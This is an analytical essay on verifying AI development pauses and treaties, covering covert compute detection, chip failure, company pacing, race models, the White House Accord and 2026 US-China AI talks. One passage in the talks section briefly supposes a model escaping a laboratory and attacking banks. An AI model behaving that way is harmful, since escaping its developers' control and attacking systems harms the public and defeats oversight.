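A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether the United States would have used up its whole lead by the end. The group said no, because it expects that by 2040 better verification, including reliable lie detectors, will make both governments very confident that no covert project exists. That addresses the risk of a hidden rival but not the loss of the national lead. The same reader pointed out that if the deal collapsed, dozens of laboratories around the world might be able to build superintelligence, compared with perhaps one before. The United States would then be their near-peer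 and have correspondingly little time to respond.

Scher and colleagues also say the United States would give up its lead under their agreement. But a halt would not require companies to publish their methods, so it would spread fewer of them than Plan A would, apart from any secrets that inspectors learned.

### Small sites and ageing chips

Inspectors would face very different tasks under the two designs. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellites can reliably detect a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws around 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide it. Smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary commercial buildings. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. The survey does not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though it describes hiding one at the upper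 end of that range as difficult.

The covert project in Plan A is well above that range. At a single site, 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 500 megawatts, as much as a power station produces. Spreading the chips across several sites would make each site less conspicuous, but it would involve more people and give inspectors more sites to find. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors would very likely discover a project of this size even without new technology.

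By contrast, MIRI's limit is 16 chips, and satellites can reliably detect only sites more than 600 times that size. A hidden site of 10,000 chips could do 150 forbidden training runs a year. Instead of relying on satellites to enforce the limit, Scher and colleagues would trace chips from the factory, require owners to report them, and use surprise inspections and informants. Even so, inspectors would have to find far smaller projects under their agreement than under Plan A, and keep finding them for longer.

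A covert project may also weaken over time as its chips fail. The reader who proposed dismantling the chip industry believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use and that a covert project would struggle to replace them. If a fifth of the surviving chips failed each year, the project's 500,000 would fall to 164,000 after five years and 54,000 after ten. Under the AI Futures Project's central estimate of the slowdown, the project would then do less than six years' worth of work at its original pace before its chips ran out. That is short of the seven years' worth it needed to pass the frozen frontier and the 14 it needed to reach superintelligence.

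A project with 3 million chips would still reach superintelligence in a little over five years, even as its chips wore out, because it needs only three and a half years' work at its original pace. The five-year chip lifetime is also one reader's impression, not a measurement. If the chips lasted twice as long, or the project found better algorithms of its own, ageing would protect the other side much less. Ageing could also help a state cheat with chips on an inspector's list, since it could report working chips as broken and keep them.

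### An algorithm that needs few chips

Both plans assume that dangerous AI will continue to need a lot of compute. Several readers of Plan A thought researchers might find a far more efficient learning method for AI, and one wanted governments to stop researchers from sharing any discoveries. The AI Futures Project replied that it was open to stricter rules if the political will existed, but that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another reader doubted that researchers would find such a method, because about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute.

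Scher and colleagues allow for this possibility by letting their research ban expand to other approaches to AI. They also say that models which gain ability by running longer on each problem, instead of through more training, may already be weakening the link between compute and capability. They believe their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but might not be if governments waited.

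One reader proposed that American and Chinese officials work in each other's laboratories and keep discoveries secret from everyone else. This secrecy would not fully solve the problem. As another reader pointed out, both governments would know about any highly efficient algorithm, and each could secretly run it on a few chips. The deal would survive only if both feared superintelligence so much that they would refuse to build it even if they suspected the other had.

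## More than two competitors: company pauses and close rivals

Both treaty proposals begin with two governments, but companies build the models, and several companies are nearly tied for the lead. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed training its next model. A company that slows down alone has to worry first about domestic competitors, which may be only weeks or months behind.

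### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September, Amodei had already called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. It proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Anthropic took the first step, the only one it could take by itself.

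The November announcement, made in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), concerned pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to secure its model weights better and improve alignment, which is how reliably a model pursues the goals its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision.

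Amodei did not offer to go much further alone. He considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He wrote, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. He wants legislation for a longer slowdown. Under one of his five principles, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

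*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue. Waiting periods would have a larger effect if companies observed them throughout the period of fastest progress.

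| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their results resemble the AI Futures Project's, but they used that group's model, so the similarity is not independent confirmation. They note that Amodei hoped in September to gain an extra year or two. If each day of waiting kept producing 2.1 days of delay, as in their 60-day case, gaining one year would take a wait of almost six months.

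The mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticized the 14-day offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post was kinder, noting that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow the company more than the delay itself.

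The estimate of two to three days also affects what a treaty should limit. If the estimate is right, a rival that secretly ignored a six-week ban on pretraining would gain very little, so almost any state could tolerate the violation, but the ban itself would also achieve very little.

### Which rival sets the margin

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months. When a leader has several rivals, the total time it takes to detect cheating and respond must be shorter than the time the closest rival needs to catch up.

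Suppose American company A is three months ahead of American company B and nine months ahead of the best Chinese company. All three companies progress at the same steady pace, and none copies the others. The table shows where they stand after a six-month pause.

| Who pauses | Company A compared with company B | American lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 months ahead | 9 months |
| Company A | 3 months behind | 6 months |
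| All American companies | 3 months ahead | 3 months |
| All American and Chinese companies | 3 months ahead | 9 months |

If A pauses alone, it loses first place after three months. The country loses much less, because B takes the lead and stays six months ahead of China however long A waits. If every American company pauses, A stays first at home, but the national lead shrinks every month. A company therefore has reason to prefer a rule that binds its domestic competitors, while its government has reason to prefer that companies pause one at a time.

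The AI Futures Project thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow. Lifland writes that the United States should nevertheless pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused a deal, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan uses up part of the American lead before anybody knows whether China will sign, so the United States could fall behind if it has overestimated that lead.

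A three-month gap between companies is less alarming than the same gap between states, because one government has authority over both companies. It can demand records, station inspectors at the companies and punish violations in court. Amodei's proposed law would require every leading company to admit evaluators. They would have to work quickly, since METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took more than eleven weeks, which is most of three months.

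A joint pause also preserves the existing ranking, so a trailing company has the same reason to refuse one that the Soviet Union had in 1961. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) examines Anthropic's earlier appeal, made in June. It quotes industry analyst Holger Mueller, who wondered whether the company wanted to freeze the competition or slow its rivals while it caught its breath. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares three days before the appeal and released Claude Fable 5 five days after it. The timing does not refute the case for a pause, but a competitor could reasonably ask for proof that Anthropic had stopped.

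### The chance that somebody cheats undetected

More parties also mean more chances for inspectors to miss something. If each of n parties has the same independent chance p of cheating without being caught, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each party has a 10 percent chance of cheating during the agreement. If inspectors miss 30 percent of violations, p, the chance that a given party cheats undetected, is 3 percent. If they miss 10 percent, p is 1 percent.

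| Parties | Inspectors miss 30% of violations | Inspectors miss 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 2% |
| 6 | 17% | 6% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 20 | 46% | 18% |

To make an agreement among six parties as reliable as one between two, inspectors must miss only a third as many violations.

Parties probably don't decide independently, since a company that suspects its competitors of cheating is more likely to cheat too. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that all ten parties cheat and a 90 percent chance that none do. If inspectors miss 30 percent of violations, the chance of at least one undetected violation is then just under 10 percent, compared with 26 percent if the parties decide independently. But when any cheating goes undetected, about three parties on average are cheating undetected.

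Not every undetected violation matters, because a party two years behind would need a much larger covert project to threaten the leader than a party two months behind. The relevant count is therefore how many parties are close enough to overtake the leader in the time it takes to detect a violation and respond.

Small violations can still add up. In the earlier example of hidden compute, the leader could overlook a covert project of up to 144,000 H100-equivalents. Five parties that each hid 40,000 would be well below that threshold individually but would exceed it together if they pooled their chips or shared results. The risk of an accident adds up even without cooperation. If each of the five projects had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be almost 10 percent, even if no project came close to overtaking anyone.

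### Restraint between firms that can hide progress

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the two-firm model in which a leader may wait for safety research to catch up, also specifies when firms would choose restraint without a government. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. Safety research advances at g, a fraction of the maximum speed of development. Firms that are level at the edge of what is safe can race together at full speed or pace themselves at g. With a constant risk of disaster beyond that edge, pacing is better for both if the annual risk exceeds

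(1 − g) × (α − β).

This is the growth in profit that both give up by slowing down. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3 for each year of full-speed progress, and safety research moves at half speed, the threshold is 10 percent a year. If it moves at nine tenths of full speed, pacing costs less and the threshold falls to 2 percent a year.

Even if both firms prefer pacing, they may still race, because each could gain by racing while the other held back. Fudenberg and Koh find that when strategies depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the state of safety research, firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, their pacing strategy is stable and racing is not. In between, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain, but firms may still race even when safety research is very fast.

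Anthropic's announcement could matter most in the middle range, if it persuaded OpenAI and Google to expect restraint. But the model doesn't include announcements, and Fudan University's analysis warns that a company can claim to have slowed down while still improving its models internally.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that starts racing in secret builds a lead of (1 − g) times the length of the hidden period before its rival can react. The table applies this to the first example. The last two columns compare profits after the cheater starts using its hidden lead with profits under pacing.

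| Capabilities stay hidden for | Cheater's lead when its rival finds out | Cheater's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | +6% | −4% |
| 6 months | 3 months | +13% | −7% |
| 12 months | 6 months | +28% | −14% |

If the cheating stays secret for six months, the cheater gains as much as the whole gap between companies A and B. Rules requiring companies to disclose internal models promptly would therefore help close rivals tolerate each other, even if the rules limited nothing else.

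### Three companies and one prize

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers more than two companies over the same period as his model of a pause between states, from automated programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each company chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys every company's future profits.

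In the main scenario, three companies race through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4.1 percent. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its compute for safety, without limiting speed, would reduce the risk only to 53.6 percent.

Slowing down this much takes a drastic cut, because chips keep accumulating. If x is the percentage of compute used for capability research, Gan's formula gives the length of the period in months as

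12 × log₂[1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)].

| Share of compute used for capability research | Length of the period |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months |
| 25% | 22 months |
| 10% | 28 months |
| 1% | 46 months |
| 0.06% | 69 months |

If one company halved its research and its rivals did not, it would finish four months later, which is more than the usual gap between American competitors. For a company at full speed, moving one percentage point of compute out of research causes a delay of about three days, roughly what the AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's six-week delay achieves.

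Companies race because each counts only part of the danger it creates. In the model, a month of delay reduces a company's expected payoff by 0.25 percent, and the company bears a third of the hazard its speed adds. Without a prize, it would accept another month of delay if this lowered the total hazard by more than 0.75 percentage points. At full speed, a month of delay would lower the hazard by 8.3 points, yet companies still race, which Gan attributes to the contest for the prize.

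If the contest is removed first and companies are then made to bear the full hazard, the first step closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between a race and the common rule. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap. That average falls to 44 percent if the race carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 percent.

The 18 months are an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would use half their compute for capability research. The contest therefore includes any other reason they have for hurrying, such as pressure from investors. When the period lasts less than about 13 months, no contest in the model can produce that share. The 69 months are even less certain, since they require compute to keep doubling every six months until there is nearly 2,900 times as much.

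The comparison between one company's restraint and a common rule is more useful than the exact dates. When one company adopts the slow pace alone, the others slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. Each company races harder when it has more competitors, as in the earlier race models.

### The White House Accord

Leading companies did make a joint commitment in 2026, but it concerned safety controls and not speed. On 29 September President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives of Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page text, which asks companies that train and deploy leading models to set up four layers of control:

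- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

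The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text creates no legal requirements, though it acknowledges that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In October the White House and leading companies released another voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation.

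Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In his model, it may lower risk by improving safety work, but it doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before by speeding up. The accord also does little to raise tolerance of cheating, because a company deciding whether to hold back needs to know what the other five are doing, and the auditors report to the board of the company they audit.

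### Open models and states outside an agreement

A state outside an agreement can openly keep developing AI without violating it. Inspectors have no right to enter that state's laboratories, and finding its project does not make it stop. The time it needs to catch up therefore limits how long the members can pause, however well they verify one another's compliance.

Open-weight models shorten that time because an outsider can download a model close to the frontier instead of starting from what it can build itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. The next table uses Gan's catch-up formula for a follower that can copy nothing more after the leaders stop. It compares an outsider 24 months behind with one that starts from a downloaded model three months behind. In the last column, the members also cut off the outsider's supply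 of new chips.

| Outsider's research compute, compared with a leading company's | 24 months behind | 3 months behind, using an open model | 3 months behind, with no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 21 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| One hundredth | 37 months | 17 months | 28 months |
| One thousandth | 56 months | 31 months | 7 years |

An open model shortens the largest outsider's catch-up time by 14 months. If the members need two months to restart, they could pause for 19 months without the open model but only five with it. This calculation somewhat overstates the effect, because downloading the weights does not provide the training data, unpublished methods or experienced staff needed to build the next model.

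Inside the group, openness could instead slow the companies down. In Gan's ideal case, every company publishes its capability findings immediately, so none can get ahead. The prize contest disappears, each company's research advances the whole industry, and the companies slow to the coordinated pace on their own. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and Gan notes that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Openness among American companies might therefore reduce the pressure to race at home but also shrink the national lead.

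### Whether a small coalition is enough

Fudan University's analysis concludes that no pause could cover everyone, because thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups work on AI. But most of them lack the chips to train a leading model. Anthropic's June proposal was for a joint pause by well-resourced laboratories in several countries, a much smaller group.

The distribution of compute supports the shorter list. The United States and China had about 90 percent of the computing power in the 2025 survey of AI supercomputers. An outsider with a thousandth of a leading company's research compute would need more than two and a half years to catch up, even starting from an open model. An agreement between two governments that controlled perhaps half a dozen companies could therefore hold for a year or two without including such outsiders. Inspectors could concentrate on the few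 parties able to overtake.

Leaving a capable developer out does not make an agreement safer, even though the table of undetected cheating shows the risk rising with every new member. A developer that might cheat as a member would certainly compete if left out, and it would not have to hide its progress. A coalition should therefore leave out only developers that could not catch up before the agreement ends.

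The remaining 10 percent of compute would have been about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, four times as many as the covert project in Plan A has. Those chips are spread over many countries, and some belong to American companies that a coalition could regulate. If one outside government gathered a quarter of them, it would have as many as that covert project and would not need to hide them.

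The number of developers that matter would also grow. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a developer that had a twenty-seventh of the necessary chips when the agreement was signed would have enough three years later without buying any more. A small coalition could delay this by restricting the sale of new chips, since few companies make them. But it would eventually have to admit more members or end its halt.

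## The US-China talks of 2026: does the leader tolerate more?

The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, and their presidents discussed AI at three summits in 2026. By early December the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not agreed to any verified limit on AI development, so neither had to decide how much cheating it could tolerate. The talks give some evidence of how a leader and a laggard bargain, but that evidence only partly fits the argument that a leader tolerates more cheating.

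### A dialogue and an alert channel

President Donald Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping held their first meeting of 2026 in Beijing in May. Lawder reported for Reuters on 14 May that the delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that they would set up a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and banks were making urgent repairs.

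*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, describes the result as an agreement to launch a dialogue between the governments. This partly revived earlier talks. American and Chinese officials had held a similar meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons.

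Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments published what they had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has almost the same wording and does not mention limits or inspections. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

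The channel was also vague. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

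Before the third summit, Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit there, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

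American descriptions of the meeting went further than the Chinese text. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the promise twice more, both times applying it only to "major" military actions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither the military promise nor the guardrails. The military promise would be hard to verify, because an outsider who sees an attack cannot tell whether a person or a machine ordered it.

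### How the positions compare with the argument

If tolerance grows with a state's lead, the United States should accept looser verification than China does. In their published accounts of the summits, neither government reported asking to inspect the other's AI development, so the prediction can only be compared with their general positions.

*U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying in May that the United States and China could have wholesome discussions "because we are in the lead". He was explaining why China was willing to talk, and he doubted there would be any discussions if China were ahead. He also expected to write American practices and values into the rules and then spread them to the rest of the world. In his view, the lead gave the United States bargaining power, which a government could use to demand strict inspections as easily as to accept weak ones.

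According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November Bessent called the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This resembles the argument that a leading state can tolerate more cheating, since both rely on the lead to protect against whatever a rival does. But a government that relies on its lead may see no need for an agreement at all.

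China asked for more rules but not for more verification. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. Xiao Qian, writing before the May summit, recommended channels for reporting major incidents, joint discussions of safety testing, and measures to build confidence in military AI. In September the governments adopted something close to the reporting channels. None of these proposals would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres, which a laggard should want if the argument is right.

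Sun Chenghao, in the same collection, is more doubtful about verification. Sun writes that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term, and that problems of verification and trust make talks harder still. On military matters, Sun would build on principles both countries already accept before attempting technical cooperation. China may have its own reasons to avoid inspection. For example, it objects to American chip controls, and a full count of its chips would help Washington tighten them.

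Xiao and Sun are academics, and in a negotiation over real limits Beijing might ask for stricter checks than they do. Their proposals show at least that a Chinese analyst can favour cooperation with the leader without wanting strict checks on it.

The alert channel is a poor test of the argument because a lead does little to protect either side if the other breaks its promise to report incidents. If a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American banks, it would do much the same damage whether the United States was two months ahead or ten. Both governments also have reason to send warnings. Xiao fears that a government could mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack, and a prompt warning might prevent that.

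Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, make a similar case from the American side. They visited Shanghai and Beijing in April to discuss the risk of people losing control of advanced AI, and concluded that there was a basis for structured talks. They argue that cooperating on this risk "is not a concession". Their argument is plausible for accidents that threaten both countries, but less relevant to a pause, in which a state could gain a decisive advantage by cheating.

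### Why a leader may tolerate less

Daley gives a reason to expect the opposite of what the argument predicts. He considers an agreement that would let both countries keep developing AI but require them to declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring. He thinks both might want this warning system if they expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and avoiding an emergency effort to catch up matters more to them than secrecy.

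If a large lead would instead be decisive and permanent, the leader has little reason to join the system. A warning gives the laggard time to respond, which weakens the advantage the leader hopes to gain. The laggard may welcome the system for the same reason. The leader's refusal would have nothing to do with whether it could survive some cheating, since it might prefer to finish the race even if it had ten months to respond.

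Daley does not claim to know whether an AI lead would be decisive, but American officials have sometimes spoken as if it would. In June, Bessent said the "biggest risk" for America on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Some of this may have been posturing before Xi's visit. If the administration believes what Bessent said, the United States has more to lose from a successful breakout than a state that is already behind, and it would want a very high chance of catching one in time.

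A leader that accepts monitoring also risks giving away the methods that keep it ahead. Daley says monitors checking a training run could learn how quickly a country can assemble compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a laboratory organises its research. If a state restricts access to protect these secrets, its rival becomes less certain that the state is complying and asks for more access. AI makes the secrets harder to protect, because a rival can store harmless-looking data and analyse it later with better systems.

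Suppose that, in the earlier example of a follower 12 points behind, the follower's inspectors learned enough to close a third of the gap. The follower would then need 9.7 months to catch a halted leader instead of 12.1. With a two-month response delay, the leader's response window would shrink from 10.1 months to 7.7, so the inspections would have removed almost a quarter of the time they were meant to protect.

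Some Americans worry about theft even without inspections. In May, Semafor asked three senators about the proposed dialogue. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, thought it would probably lead to intellectual property theft. Andy Kim, another Democrat, was open to it but wanted details, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported it. Semafor also cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos.

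Fear of exposure can also make a leader want lighter verification. Inspection is usually mutual, so a leader with valuable secrets may propose light inspection for both sides to keep foreign inspectors out of its own laboratories. It would then look tolerant of cheating when it was mainly protecting itself, as the Joint Staff partly was over cruise missiles in the START debate. The laggard can also fear inspectors more than the leader does. In the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven, the Soviet Union wanted three.

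### Why a laggard may accept weak checks

A laggard that expects to lose a race risks less by signing an agreement. If the agreement would leave the two states with equal influence over AI, even an unreliable one may be better for it than near-certain defeat.

Gan's payoffs for a pause show how strong this effect could be. As before, each state gets 2.5 from a joint pause that leaves them with equal control, or 0.6 if its rival breaks out. This time, suppose that one state is more likely to win a race. If its chance of winning is p, a race is worth

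0.6 × (1 + 4p) − 0.8.

A state that intends to comply should sign if the chance that its rival breaks out successfully is no greater than

(2.5 − value of a race) / (2.5 − 0.6).

| State's chance of winning a race | Value of a race | Highest chance of a successful breakout at which it should sign |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.72 | 41% |
| 60% | 1.24 | 66% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 79% |
| 40% | 0.76 | 92% |
| 20% | 0.28 | 100% |

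The leader in the first row needs much better protection than the laggard in the last. The laggard would sign even if it were sure the leader would cheat and succeed, because in Gan's game a race between two states is twice as likely to end in catastrophe as a breakout by one. If a race were only as dangerous as a breakout, the race would be worth 2.56 to the leader, more than the pause. The leader would then refuse even an agreement that its rival was certain to keep, as Daley's argument suggests.

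A government may also tolerate weaker checks in an agreement that keeps it ahead than in one that makes its rival an equal. If the leader could still expect 80 percent of the control after the pause, it would accept up to a 62 percent chance of a successful breakout, instead of 41 percent. American officials accepted the unequal missile numbers of 1972 partly because they remained free to exploit their lead in warheads.

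China may not be as far behind as the laggard in the table's last row. Its best open models are only months behind, and a government that expected to catch up would have more to lose by trusting a weak agreement. The payoffs are illustrative. The table also assumes that the state deciding whether to sign will comply, but a laggard might accept weak checks because it plans to cheat.

### Willingness to sign and ability to survive

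A state can be willing to sign an agreement even if it could not survive a violation by its rival. The laggard in the last row of the table would have no time to respond to cheating, but it would accept almost any verification. The leader might have ten months to respond and still refuse to sign.

| State | Could it respond before a cheater draws level? | Would it accept weak verification? |
|---|---|---|
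| Leader that expects rough equality in the long run | Probably | Perhaps, if inspections protect its secrets |
| Leader that expects a lasting monopoly | Probably | Probably not, and it may reject strict verification too |
| Laggard that expects to catch up | No, it is already behind | Probably not |
| Laggard that expects to lose | No, it is already behind | Perhaps, if the agreement promises a tie |

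Diplomatic records can show only what governments were willing to accept. The 2026 record shows even less, because the United States and China agreed to talk and exchange warnings without giving up any AI research. American reluctance to accept guardrails does not prove that the United States could not survive Chinese cheating, and Xi's calls for coordination do not show that China could survive American cheating.

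We would need to know each country's response window and likely detection delay to judge whether it could survive cheating. Negotiating a real limit might reveal some of this, if each government had to name the smallest violation it needed to detect and how soon. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but according to AsiaOne, the issue left to settle there is tariffs.
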